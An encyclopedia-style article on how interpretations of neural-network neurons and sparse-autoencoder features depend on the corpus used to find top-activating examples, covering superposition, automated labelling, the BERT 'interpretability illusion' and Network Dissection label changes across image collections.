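# How the Interpretation of Neurons and Features Depends on the Dataset

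## How a corpus enters the interpretation of a neuron or feature

In research on the inner workings of neural networks, dataset dependence means that a part of a network seems to do one thing when researchers study it on one corpus (a collection of texts or images) and something else when they study it on another. The term also covers cases where a tool for finding such parts finds different ones when the corpus changes. Both can happen because researchers usually interpret a part by searching a corpus for the inputs that make it respond most strongly and describing what those inputs have in common, rather than by working out its meaning directly from the network's numbers. A search through news articles may therefore give a different answer from a search through computer code.

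A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-2 reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It turns each token into a list of numbers, called an activation vector, which a stack of layers then updates one layer at a time. A *neuron* is one coordinate of an activation vector, and its value, called its activation, varies from token to token. Most neurons in this literature are in the MLP blocks, the parts of a layer that process each token's vector separately. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, has 6,400 of these neurons in each of its 48 layers, or 307,200 in total. Each block adds its output to the residual stream, a vector that carries information from layer to layer. A *unit* is whatever someone is trying to interpret, whether a neuron or something built from many neurons.

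### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed that the meaningful elements of a network are *directions*, which are weighted sums of the neurons in a layer. For example, adding 0.6 times one neuron's activation to 0.8 times another's gives a number that a researcher can follow through a text as she would follow a single neuron's activation. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

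The more general notion is necessary because many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to several unrelated inputs. One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images optimised to excite it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork, so Olah and colleagues ruled out some subtle property that cats and cars share. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Anyone who searched only a collection of journal articles for that neuron's strongest examples would probably call it a "citation neuron", a name that would fit those examples but leave out most of what the neuron responds to.

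The usual explanation is *superposition*. A layer with *d* neurons has room for only *d* directions at right angles, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can use the extra directions as long as few are active at a time, because the interference between them then stays small. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in small networks that had to store, for example, five features in two dimensions, and varied how rarely each feature occurred. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives the expected proportions as active features ≪ neurons ≪ features ≪ possible patterns of active features. With more features than neurons, some neurons have to help represent several features.

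Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several features. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, A to D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the ambiguous neuron even though nothing is in superposition. This was one reason the group stopped trying to build models whose neurons each respond to one feature and began taking ordinary models apart after training.

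### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The tool they used is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small second network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vectors from a few active components at a time. Each component is a *feature*, which many papers call a latent, and the full set is the SAE's *dictionary*. Training starts with a corpus. The researchers run it through the language model and save the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ at one chosen layer for every token. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder then turns $\mathbf{x}$ into one number per feature:

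$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{W}^{\text{enc}}_{i}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b^{\text{enc}}_i\right)$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a feature whose evidence falls short of its threshold is simply off. The decoder rebuilds the vector by adding up the directions of the features that are on, each in proportion to its activation:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i}$$

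So every feature has two sides, an activation on each token and a direction in the model. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\big[R(\mathbf{x}) + \lambda\,S(\mathbf{x})\big]$$

where

$$R(\mathbf{x}) = \lVert \hat{\mathbf{x}} - \mathbf{x} \rVert^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad S(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{i=1}^{F} \lVert \mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{i} \rVert\, f_i(\mathbf{x})$$

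$R$ is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one. $S$ adds up the feature activations, each multiplied by the length of that feature's direction, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily this sum is penalized. Raising $\lambda$ makes fewer features fire on each token, which makes each feature easier to interpret but the reconstruction less accurate. Templeton and colleagues chose a setting at which fewer than 300 features fired on the average token, out of dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some newer SAEs drop this penalty. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) used the TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features on each token, in this case 32, and sets the others to zero.

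The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}$ is an average over the SAE training corpus. A concept that never occurs there adds nothing to the loss, so training does not push the SAE to learn a feature for it, and rare concepts compete with common ones for the limited number of features. Templeton and colleagues found a regular relation between a concept's frequency and the dictionary size needed for it to have its own feature. The limit is not strict, since some features in their SAEs fired on images of the right subject even though the SAEs were trained only on text.

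Features do appear to be cleaner units than neurons. When the same group inspected 50 random features and 50 random neurons by hand, the neurons typically fired in several unrelated contexts and were much harder to interpret. But a feature is an unlabeled vector of numbers, and naming it requires another corpus.

### From a corpus to a label

The routine is the same for neurons and features. Researchers run a corpus $D$ through the model and record the unit's activation $a_u(d,t)$ at each token $t$ of each text $d$. They rank the texts by their highest activation, $\max_t a_u(d,t)$, and keep the first $k$. These are the *top-activating examples*, written $T_k(u,D)$. A person or a language model then describes what the examples share, and that short description is the *label*. If $E$ stands for whoever writes it, then

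$$\text{label}(u,D) = E\big(u,\;T_k(u,D)\big)$$

Because the formula includes the corpus, a label belongs to the pair of unit and corpus, not to the unit alone. Text cannot influence the label if $D$ contains nothing of its kind, or if it activates the unit even slightly less than the $k$ strongest examples do. For example, if the neuron with the four meanings responds slightly more to citations than to Korean, twenty citations are enough to exclude every Korean sentence from the top twenty, and a larger corpus with more citations would still exclude them. Two corpora can also supply entirely different examples that deserve the same description, so different examples are evidence of dataset dependence only when they call for a different label.

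The label also depends on the label writer, $E$. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts labels for neurons and features, lists two labels for the same unit in GPT-2 small. The label generated by the language model GPT-4 Turbo describes a unit that responds to words for personal names or locations, while the one generated by GPT-5 with the same method describes a particular basketball player and runs of repeated numerals. A comparison of corpora therefore has to use the same label writer throughout.

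Researchers knew early on that examples can miss part of what a neuron responds to. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. One drew on the images that most excite those neurons in ImageNet, a standard image dataset. They still allowed that a rare second kind of image might also excite the neurons. Bricken and colleagues wanted a feature's description to hold beyond the top examples, on a diverse dataset that includes artificial or unusual texts written to test it.

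### Automated interpretation since 2023

Researchers cannot make seven arguments for every neuron in a model with hundreds of thousands of them. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label neurons instead, and most current labelling is based on their method, known as *automated interpretation*. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure. The OpenAI team ran 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from GPT-2 XL's training data through the model. For each neuron, they picked the five excerpts, or one in 12,000, with the highest activation on any single token. They gave GPT-4 these excerpts, with an activation value beside every token, and it generated a label. GPT-4 then used the label to predict the neuron's activations on unseen excerpts,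 and the label's score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons have a label that scores at least 0.8, and that the vast majority score poorly. It adds that even a high-scoring label could fail badly on text unlike the corpus, since the label only describes a correlation. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applied a stricter standard, that a neuron should activate on all texts that mention the labelled concept and on no others, and reported high error rates even among the labels with the highest confidence.

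Later work still relies on a corpus but has changed nearly every other step. Researchers now mostly interpret SAE features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied the OpenAI procedure to these features and found higher scores than for neurons, though the first five features in one dictionary still ranged from −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object") to 0.57. Lee and colleagues replaced the long columns of activation values with plain text and a list of the most active tokens, which cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. The new format improved the labels written by GPT-3.5 but made no difference to those written by the stronger GPT-4. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 using earlier methods.

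A feature's label also depends on which examples are chosen from the corpus. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) showed the label writer 40 examples of 32 tokens each. When all the examples came from the feature's strongest activations, the labels were concise and specific but often failed on weaker activations. Examples from every tenth of the activation range gave broader labels, which were sometimes too vague to be useful. Paulo and Belrose found a related pattern without writing any labels. They gave a language model four texts from the strongest tenth of a feature's activations and one from the weakest, and it picked out the odd one 51% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The texts that activate a feature strongly therefore often look different from those that activate it weakly, and a list of top examples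 includes only the strong ones.

Other recent methods add information from outside the input text or split up the examples. Neuronpedia now offers a method that shows the label writer the 24 tokens around the strongest activation and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating language-model agents to separate the meanings of a polysemantic neuron, and reports labels that predict activations better than those from a single pass. It also characterises a neuron by the texts that activate it strongly, so it cannot find a meaning that no text in the corpus expresses.

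### Where the corpora come in

A study of SAE features uses text for three purposes. The SAE learns to reconstruct a model's activations on the *SAE training corpus*. Researchers then search the *example corpus* for a feature's top-activating examples and test the feature's label on the *scoring corpus*. Many studies use the same collection for all three.

| Study | SAE training corpus | Example corpus | Scoring corpus |
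|---|---|---|---|
| Bills and colleagues | none (the units are neurons) | 60,000 excerpts from GPT-2's training data | excerpts new to the label writer |
| Templeton and colleagues | text resembling part of Claude's pretraining text | the same text | the same text |
| Paulo and colleagues, SAEs for Llama 3.1 8b | RedPajama-v2, a large web collection | 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2 | other passages from that sample |

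*Pretraining text* is the broad mix of web pages, books and code from which a language model first learns. Using one collection for both the examples and the test is convenient, but a good score is then little evidence that an interpretation holds on other text, because the test misses the same kinds of text as the examples.

Paulo and colleagues also labelled features using different text from the text the SAEs were trained on. They ran RedPajama-v2 through SAEs that someone else had trained for Google's Gemma 2 9b. In a dictionary of 131,000 features, 15% never fired in 10 million tokens. With the same model and SAE, only 1% never fired on the Pile, an open collection closer to the SAE's training data. Passage length also mattered. When passages were 1,024 tokens long, as in the SAE's training, instead of 256, 5% of features never fired. A feature that never fires has no examples and so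 no label, and a researcher who saw only the 15% figure might have mistaken thousands of working features for dead ones.

### A fixed unit on new text, or new features from new text

"Changing the corpus" can refer to two different experiments. In one, a researcher keeps the model and the SAE fixed and searches new text for examples, so only $T_k(u,D)$ can change. Templeton and colleagues did this on a small scale with a feature that fired on the misspelt variable "rihgt" in a Python program. The feature also fired on the same mistake in C and Scheme, so it was not specific to Python. It did not fire on the misspelling in an English sentence, which ruled out typing errors in general. It did fire on division by zero and on invalid arguments to a function, and they settled on the label "errors in code". The feature stayed the same, but each new set of examples ruled out one interpretation of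 it. Similarly, neuron 221 in Google's language model BERT seemed to mean something different on each of three corpora.

Alternatively, the researcher trains a new SAE on new text and compares the dictionaries. The loss is now averaged over different activations, so features may appear, vanish, split or merge, and a feature in one dictionary may have no counterpart in the other to compare labels with. Neurons stay the same unless someone retrains the language model.

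In practice, it is easy to confuse the effect of the corpus used to train an SAE with the effect of the corpus from which a feature's examples are taken. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text that contained no conversations in the format people use with Claude, yet several features fired across such conversations. One of the most reliable had top examples from ordinary text about dialogue and assistants. Examining that feature on real chats would show whether its label still fits, but not whether an SAE trained on chats would have split it into several more specific features or found something the original SAE lacked. A researcher who trains a new SAE on chats and also takes the examples from chats changes both corpora at once, and cannot tell from the new labels alone which change made the difference.

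## One BERT neuron, three corpora, three meanings

In the much-cited paper *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activate neuron 221 in BERT's last layer, searching separately in Quora questions, Wikipedia passages, and novels. Each corpus suggested a clear description of the neuron, and anyone who had searched only that corpus would have had little reason to doubt it. But the three descriptions were incompatible. They called this an "interpretability illusion" because the neuron appears to encode one simple concept but in fact encodes something far more complex.

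### What neuron 221 is

BERT differs from GPT-2 in ways that affect how widely the result applies. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (*BERT*, 2018) trained the model on two tasks. In the first, they selected 15% of the tokens, hid most of them, and had BERT predict the originals from the words on both sides. In the second, BERT received two passages and predicted whether the second had followed the first in the original document. It makes this prediction from the vector of a special classification token at the start of every input. That vector can contain information from the entire input, so researchers often use it as a summary of a sentence.

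Bolukbasi and colleagues used BERT-base, the smaller of the two original versions, without training it further on any task. For each sentence $s$ they took the last-layer vector of the classification token, $\mathbf{h}(s)$, which has 768 coordinates. Neuron 221 is one of these coordinates. Each sentence therefore gives the neuron a single activation, and there is no need to search for the token on which it is highest. A direction $\mathbf{v}$ that mixes all 768 coordinates also gives one number per sentence:

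$$a_{\mathbf{v}}(s) = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}(s)$$

This let the group compare neurons with random directions. If the neurons are meaningful parts of the network, their top sentences should have more in common than those of random directions.

### What the annotators found

The study used 624,712 sentences from four corpora: the Quora questions, Wikipedia, novels, and QNLI, a question-answering dataset whose passages also come from Wikipedia. Annotators read sentences in sets of ten and noted whether they saw a pattern. Some sets held the sentences from one corpus that most activated a neuron or a random direction, while others held sentences drawn at random, and the annotators did not know which kind they were reading. The corpora averaged about 156,000 sentences each, so a top-ten set contains roughly one in every 15,600 sentences in a corpus.

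Bolukbasi and colleagues published the share of sets in which annotators saw a pattern, but not confidence intervals. For each share, the table adds the implied number of sets and an approximate 95% confidence interval, assuming the sets are independent.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets | Sets with a pattern | Share | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of a neuron | 25 | 20 | 80% | 61–91% |
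| Top of a random direction | 33 | 27 | 82% | 66–91% |
| Random draw | 29 | 4 | 14% | 6–31% |

The annotators usually found no theme in ten randomly drawn sentences, although people can find one in almost any ten sentences if they try hard enough. Most of the patterns in the top-activating sets were therefore real. But these patterns were just as common for random directions as for neurons. A researcher who finds a clear theme in a neuron's top ten sentences has therefore learned something about those sentences, but very little about whether the neuron is a special part of BERT.

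The samples are too small to show that neurons and random directions are equally interpretable. The true rate for neurons could be 20 percentage points higher or lower than the rate for random directions and still be compatible with these numbers. Several sets may also come from the same neuron, in which case the intervals are too narrow. In the control, random directions produced coherent sets of top examples about four times out of five, so a coherent set need not come from a meaningful neuron.

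Annotators also compared each neuron's patterns across the four corpora and found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. If a neuron has a pattern on 80% of the corpora, or 3.2 of them on average, the number of distinct patterns would average 1 if meanings were stable and about 3.2 if they changed with every corpus. The observed 2.5 is closer to 3.2, so neuron 221 does not seem to be a rare exception, although some patterns did recur across corpora.

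Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words) and BooksCorpus, a collection of books (800 million words), so Wikipedia passages and novels are both ordinary text for this model. Neuron 221 still seemed to mean different things on them, so unfamiliar text alone does not explain the difference.

### Why each corpus gives a clear but different answer

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed three causes, two of which concern the geometry of BERT's sentence vectors. One is that different corpora occupy different regions of the space. The group showed this with a linear classifier, which predicts a sentence's corpus from a weighted sum of its vector's coordinates. Such a classifier can only work if flat boundaries roughly separate the corpora. Because the regions differ, the Quora sentences furthest along a direction can be quite unlike the Wikipedia sentences furthest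 along it.

Separate regions explain why the top sentences differ between corpora, but not why the ten sentences from a single corpus resemble one another. To explain that resemblance, the group pointed to local clustering, the tendency of sentences close together in the space to be similar in content or form. Their locality score, which measures how tightly the top-activating sentences cluster, was 0.026 against a baseline of 0.010, so the sentences at the far end of a direction tend to be neighbours.

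A simplified model shows how the two causes combine. Suppose that a corpus consists of clusters of similar sentences. The vector of a sentence in cluster $j$ is then the cluster's centre $\mathbf{c}_j$ plus a small individual deviation $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$, and its activation along $\mathbf{v}$ is

$$\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h}(s) = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{c}_j + \mathbf{v}\cdot\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}$$

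If the deviations are small compared with the distances between clusters, the first term determines the ranking, and the top ten sentences all come from the cluster whose centre lies furthest along $\mathbf{v}$, so they have an obvious theme. The same is true of nearly every other direction, although the top sentences may come from a different cluster. This would explain why random directions looked as meaningful as neurons.

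Suppose that, in a corpus of questions, a neuron has an average activation of 2.0 on the cluster about exams, 1.1 on the cluster about diets and −0.5 on the cluster about visas. In an encyclopedia, the same neuron averages 0.9 on sentences about warships and 0.1 on sentences about beetles. Someone who searched the questions for top examples would call it an "exam neuron", while someone who searched the encyclopedia would call it a "warship neuron". Yet the neuron activates less on the warship sentences than on the questions about diets, which the "exam neuron" label leaves out. Each label describes only the cluster with the highest average activation in its corpus. Comparing the activation values would reveal part of the problem here, but a list of top examples usually shows only the ranking. Pooling the two corpora would not help, because exam questions would still fill the top ten.

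The remaining cause is the annotators' readiness to see patterns, which the 14% figure for random sets roughly measures. If annotators also saw a false pattern in 14% of the neuron sets that had no real one, then about 77% of the neuron sets had a real pattern, compared with the 80% reported. Annotators may see false patterns more often when sentences are loosely similar, as neighbours in the space often are, and a control made of unrelated sentences would not capture that. Even so, this readiness alone seems unlikely to explain the gap between 14% and 80%. Geometry probably accounts for most of the effect, though the study did not measure each cause separately.

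### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

A neuron's activation might still carry a stable meaning that the top ten sentences fail to reveal. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguished concepts by how much of the space they cover:

- A *global* concept keeps the same relation to a direction on any text. If the concept is formality, for example, sentences become more formal along the direction whether they come from Quora or from a novel.
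- A *dataset-level* concept has such a relation within one corpus but not across corpora.
- A *local* concept holds only in a small region of the space, such as the cluster that supplies the top ten sentences. Elsewhere along the direction, even in the same corpus, the activation says little about it.

In the invented example, "exams" is a local concept. A researcher who names the neuron after it makes two mistakes, because the label fails for weaker activations on the same corpus and also fails on other corpora. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025), which proposes a framework for testing neuron labels, describes the illusion as neurons looking interpretable to someone who sees only the most strongly activating inputs from one dataset. Telling the three kinds of concept apart requires data from the whole range of activations, not just a list of top examples.

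The group ordered the sentences of a corpus by a neuron's activation, divided them into five bins from lowest to highest, and measured how often a given word occurred in each bin. The relation between neuron and word was *monotonic* if the word's frequency rose at every step or fell at every step. On a single corpus, about 23–30% of neuron–word pairs were monotonic, depending on the corpus, but only 1.9% were monotonic on all four.

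These percentages are easy to misread. Five different frequencies can come in $5! = 120$ orders, of which one rises throughout and one falls throughout. If the order were a matter of chance, the probability of a monotonic relation on one corpus would be

$$\frac{2}{5!} = \frac{1}{60} \approx 1.7\%$$

This is close to 1.9%, which might suggest that the result on all four corpora is no better than chance. But 1.7% is the probability for one corpus. If the orders on the four corpora are independent, the probability of a monotonic relation on all of them is

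$$\left(\frac{1}{60}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{12{,}960{,}000} \approx 0.000008\%$$

The observed rate is about 250,000 times higher.

That comparison is too generous because it assumes that a neuron has no relation to any word even within a single corpus, which the 23–30% figures contradict. A stricter baseline accepts those rates and assumes only that relations on different corpora are independent. The expected share on all four corpora is then between $0.23^4$, or 0.3%, and $0.30^4$, or 0.8%. The observed 1.9% is still more than twice the upper figure, but the excess could be unrelated to meaning. Common words have steadier counts than rare ones, so they may be monotonic on every corpus for that reason alone.

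The direction of the trend is better evidence. In 1.6% of all pairs, the word's frequency moved the same way on all four corpora. In the other 0.3%, the relation was monotonic on every corpus, but the word's frequency rose with activation on some and fell on others. If the direction on each corpus were a coin toss, only one in eight of the consistently monotonic pairs, or about 0.24% of all pairs, would agree on all four. The actual figure is nearly seven times as high, and steadier counts for common words cannot explain the difference.

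Some directions in BERT probably track the same thing across corpora, and Bolukbasi and colleagues saw tentative evidence for global concepts, but these are in the minority. Most of the word relations that hold on one corpus are not monotonic on all four, as one would expect of dataset-level concepts. The test also gives little information about what the global concepts are. For example, a neuron that tracked sentence length could shift the frequency of commas and conjunctions on every corpus without representing anything a reader would infer from a list of example sentences. And since the percentages count pairs of neurons and words, they do not give the share of neurons with a global meaning. A few neurons could account for most of the consistent pairs.

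### How far the result reaches

The evidence from annotators covers at most 25 of BERT's 768 last-layer neurons. The group also looked briefly at layers 2 and 7 and saw similar results, but did not study a second model in the same detail. The paper therefore shows that the illusion occurs, but gives only a rough idea of how common it is.

The choice of vector may have made the illusion more likely. Devlin and colleagues warned that the classification token's vector is not a meaningful sentence representation without fine-tuning, because it was trained only to predict whether two passages were consecutive. Using one vector per sentence also makes the annotators' task harder. With an activation for every token, they can see which word triggered the neuron. Here they had ten whole sentences, which might share a subject, tense, length or tone, and no way to see which of these mattered.

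Neuron 221 also differs from the MLP neurons that later studies label. A function such as ReLU acts on each MLP neuron separately, which makes features somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons. Neuron 221 is a coordinate of a layer's output, where this effect is much weaker. That makes it less surprising that a random direction does as well as a neuron there, and applying the result to MLP neurons would require repeating the control on them. The change of meaning between corpora does not depend on this difference, because the clustering argument applies to any unit whose top examples come from one small region.

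A more basic gap is the lack of a causal test. The study shows which kinds of sentences go with a high activation, but not whether BERT uses the neuron. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* describes a way to check. The researcher chooses a task that depends on the labelled concept, such as one that involves years, and replaces the neuron's activation with its value on a different input. If the label correctly describes the neuron's role, the model's output should change as the concept predicts. The share of replacements that produce this change measures how far the neuron carries the concept in the model's computation.

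In BERT as originally trained, the last-layer vector of the classification token is used only to judge whether one passage follows another, while hidden words are predicted from other tokens' vectors. A causal test of neuron 221 would therefore have to check whether changing the neuron changes that judgement. It may be that none of the three descriptions relates to what BERT computes from the neuron. One of them might, but comparing the corpora could not have shown which.

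### Replies and later tests

Researchers can avoid choosing a corpus by constructing the input themselves. In *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023) adapted a method from computer vision to build an input that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. They started with a random vector in place of a single word and adjusted it over 5,000 steps, each time in the direction that raised the neuron's activation. The vector did not have to match any real word. They did this for 924 neurons, 77 in each of BERT's 12 layers, and also tried every word in BERT's vocabulary on each neuron.

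The artificial inputs reached an average activation of 42.5, while the best real word reached only 1.3. Baeumel and colleagues concluded that naming a neuron after its most activating word misses most of what it can respond to. But the artificial inputs did not correspond to readable words. Their average cosine similarity to the nearest word was 0.12, where 1 means identical directions. "Sofa" scores 0.67 with "couch" and 0.15 with "unit". In 99.7% of cases, the word nearest to the artificial input was not the word that activated the neuron most. An artificial input seemed to come close to real words only when the researchers optimised it for 250 to 450 neurons at once.

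Without using a corpus, the experiment supports the view that single BERT neurons do not represent simple concepts. Its 3% figure needs care because the comparison was with single words, and a full sentence might activate a neuron much more strongly. The artificial vectors also lie in a different part of the space from real words, so BERT never receives anything like them in normal use. They produced one description that nobody could read, whereas the corpora had produced several that were readable but conflicting. Using a corpus restricts what a researcher can see, but it also ensures that the inputs are realistic.

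The random-direction control has a recent counterpart in work on SAEs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), reports an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues (2026) in which the features' directions stayed frozen at random values. Automated interpretation gave this dictionary a score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one, so a language model could predict when the features would fire almost as well in either case. The experiment does not exactly repeat the 2021 control, since an SAE feature also has a threshold below which it is off. But it suggests that replacing human annotators with a language model and a numerical score does not remove the original difficulty.

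Causal tests give mixed results on whether trained dictionaries outperform random ones. According to Shi and colleagues, the random dictionary matched the trained one on RAVEL, a benchmark for editing what a model represents about a subject. But in a separate study that tried to control a model's behaviour on a specific task by editing a few features, a dictionary with frozen random directions did much worse than a trained one. Shi and colleagues distinguish the two questions raised by the BERT study, saying that testing a description on other corpora can show that it is specific to one corpus, but that an intervention is needed to tell whether the model uses the direction.

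The most direct argument that some neurons escape the illusion comes from Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*. They studied *next-token neurons*, which are MLP neurons whose main effect is to make the model predict one particular token. One such neuron in GPT-2 Large promotes "go" and is highly active after "while baseball stadiums can come and". To find these neurons, they compared each neuron's output weights $\mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}$ with the vector $\mathbf{e}^t$ that represents each token $t$ in the vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

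$$s = \max_{t\in\mathcal{V}}\ \langle \mathbf{w}_{\text{out}}, \mathbf{e}^t\rangle$$

A high score means the neuron pushes the model strongly towards one token. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in each of the last five layers were kept.

Neo and colleagues gave two reasons why the BERT result may not apply to these neurons. They expected a next-token neuron to behave consistently because it predicts its token regardless of context. They also drew their examples from the Pile, which combines code, books, academic writing and other sources. They ran 10,000 Pile prompts through the model and kept the 20 that activated each neuron most. Across 50 pairs of a neuron and an attention head (a part of the model that moves information between tokens), every set of top prompts came from at least two of the Pile's component datasets, and the median was four.

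The first reason is strong for the neuron's effect on the model's output. The score $s$ comes from the weights alone, so the label "promotes *go*" does not depend on any corpus. But the three descriptions of neuron 221 concerned the inputs that activate it, and the corpus can still affect descriptions of that kind. Neo and colleagues found that one attention head activates the "number" neuron in phrases about rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and another does so for identification numbers, such as "passport number". A corpus of music journalism would probably show mainly the first use, and a corpus of official forms the second. The token would be the same in both, but the descriptions of when the neuron fires would differ.

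The mixed corpus gives weaker protection against the illusion. A set of 20 prompts counts as coming from two datasets even if 19 of them come from the same one. More importantly, Neo and colleagues ranked all the prompts together, while Bolukbasi and colleagues ranked each corpus separately, and the separate rankings revealed the conflict. Neo and colleagues accepted that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations only in one kind of text, and they did not study weaker activations. Ranking the prompts within each part of the Pile would test their argument more directly. A next-token neuron should promote the same token in code as in novels, and the researcher could then check whether the contexts that activate it also fit the same description.

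## Image neurons labelled with different picture collections

Researchers who study image classifiers often use a formula to choose a neuron's label instead of asking people what its top examples share. This removes one suspected cause of the BERT illusion, the annotators' readiness to see patterns, but the labels still depend heavily on the picture collection.

### How Network Dissection labels a neuron

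*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a labelling method that later studies still build on. It applies to convolutional networks, in which each neuron has an activation map, a grid of activation values covering the image. The method needs pictures in which every region is already labelled with what it shows. Bau and colleagues merged five annotated collections into one, called Broden, with 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes.

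The procedure has four steps:

1. Run every picture $x$ through the network and record the activation map of neuron $u$.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of the neuron's activations exceed, counting all positions in all pictures.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels that reach the threshold. Call this region $M_u(x)$.
4. Compare it with $L_c(x)$, the region annotated with concept $c$, by computing the *intersection over union*:

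$$\text{IoU}(u,c) = \frac{\sum_x |M_u(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_u(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The numerator is the number of pixels that belong to both regions, and the denominator is the number that belong to at least one. The neuron's label is the concept with the highest score, provided that the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since two regions of equal size need to share only about 8% of their area to pass it.

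Bau and colleagues also ran a version of the random-direction control. They replaced the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, with random mixtures of those neurons that together carried the same information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, whereas in BERT random directions had looked as meaningful as neurons. The drop is good evidence that single neurons in AlexNet are more meaningful than random directions, but all the scores came from Broden, so the experiment doesn't show whether a neuron would keep its label on other pictures.

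### One network, two collections

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested this on a ResNet18 network trained on the Places365 collection to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They applied Network Dissection twice with the same network and formula, once using 19,733 pictures from ADE20K and once using 10,103 from Pascal, both of which are parts of Broden. In the layer they examined, 123 neurons passed the 0.04 threshold on both collections.

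About half of these neurons received very different labels. The paper reports 60 (49%) in its main text and 69 (56%) in its appendix. In the published list, only 24 neurons have exactly the same label for both collections. Others have labels that differ only in wording, such as "plane" and "airplane".

| Neuron | Label on ADE20K (IoU) | Label on Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 463 | snow (0.059) | snow (0.118) |
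| 9 | plant (0.082) | potted plant (0.194) |
| 446 | pool table (0.193) | TV monitor (0.086) |
| 239 | pool table (0.069) | horse (0.171) |
| 384 | washer (0.043) | bicycle (0.201) |
| 257 | tent (0.042) | bus (0.279) |

Seven neurons were labelled "pool table" on ADE20K. On Pascal, the same neurons were labelled as detectors of airplanes, ceilings, horses, food, birds, motorbikes and TV monitors. Anyone who had used only ADE20K would have concluded that the network devotes seven neurons to pool tables, while anyone who had used only Pascal would have seen no sign that these neurons have anything in common.

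The scores only partly indicate which labels will change with the dataset. "Tent" and "washer" barely passed the threshold, so a careful researcher might have distrusted them. But neuron 446 scored 0.193 for "pool table", one of the higher values in the ADE20K list, and its label still changed.

Some of these neurons might respond to both concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues ruled this explanation out because only 7 of the 69 neurons in the appendix scored above 0.04 for both labels. But their check can miss such neurons, because IoU also depends on how common a concept is. Each neuron's marked region covers about 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept covers a smaller share $q$, its score cannot exceed $q/0.005$, even if the neuron responds to every instance. For example, only 0.5% of ADE20K pictures contain a dog. If a dog fills 4% of such a picture on average, dogs cover 0.02% of all pixels, and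 no neuron can score above 0.04 for "dog". A neuron that responded to both pool tables and dogs would therefore fail the test on ADE20K.

### Different pictures or different concepts

ADE20K and Pascal differ both in their pictures and in the concepts their annotators used. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a general formula for labelling that keeps the two apart:

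$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c\in C}\ \widehat{\text{sim}}(u,c;D)$$

Here $D$ is the collection of pictures, $C$ is the list of available concepts, and $\widehat{\text{sim}}$ is any measure of how well a concept matches the neuron, such as IoU. Changing either $D$ or $C$ can change the label.

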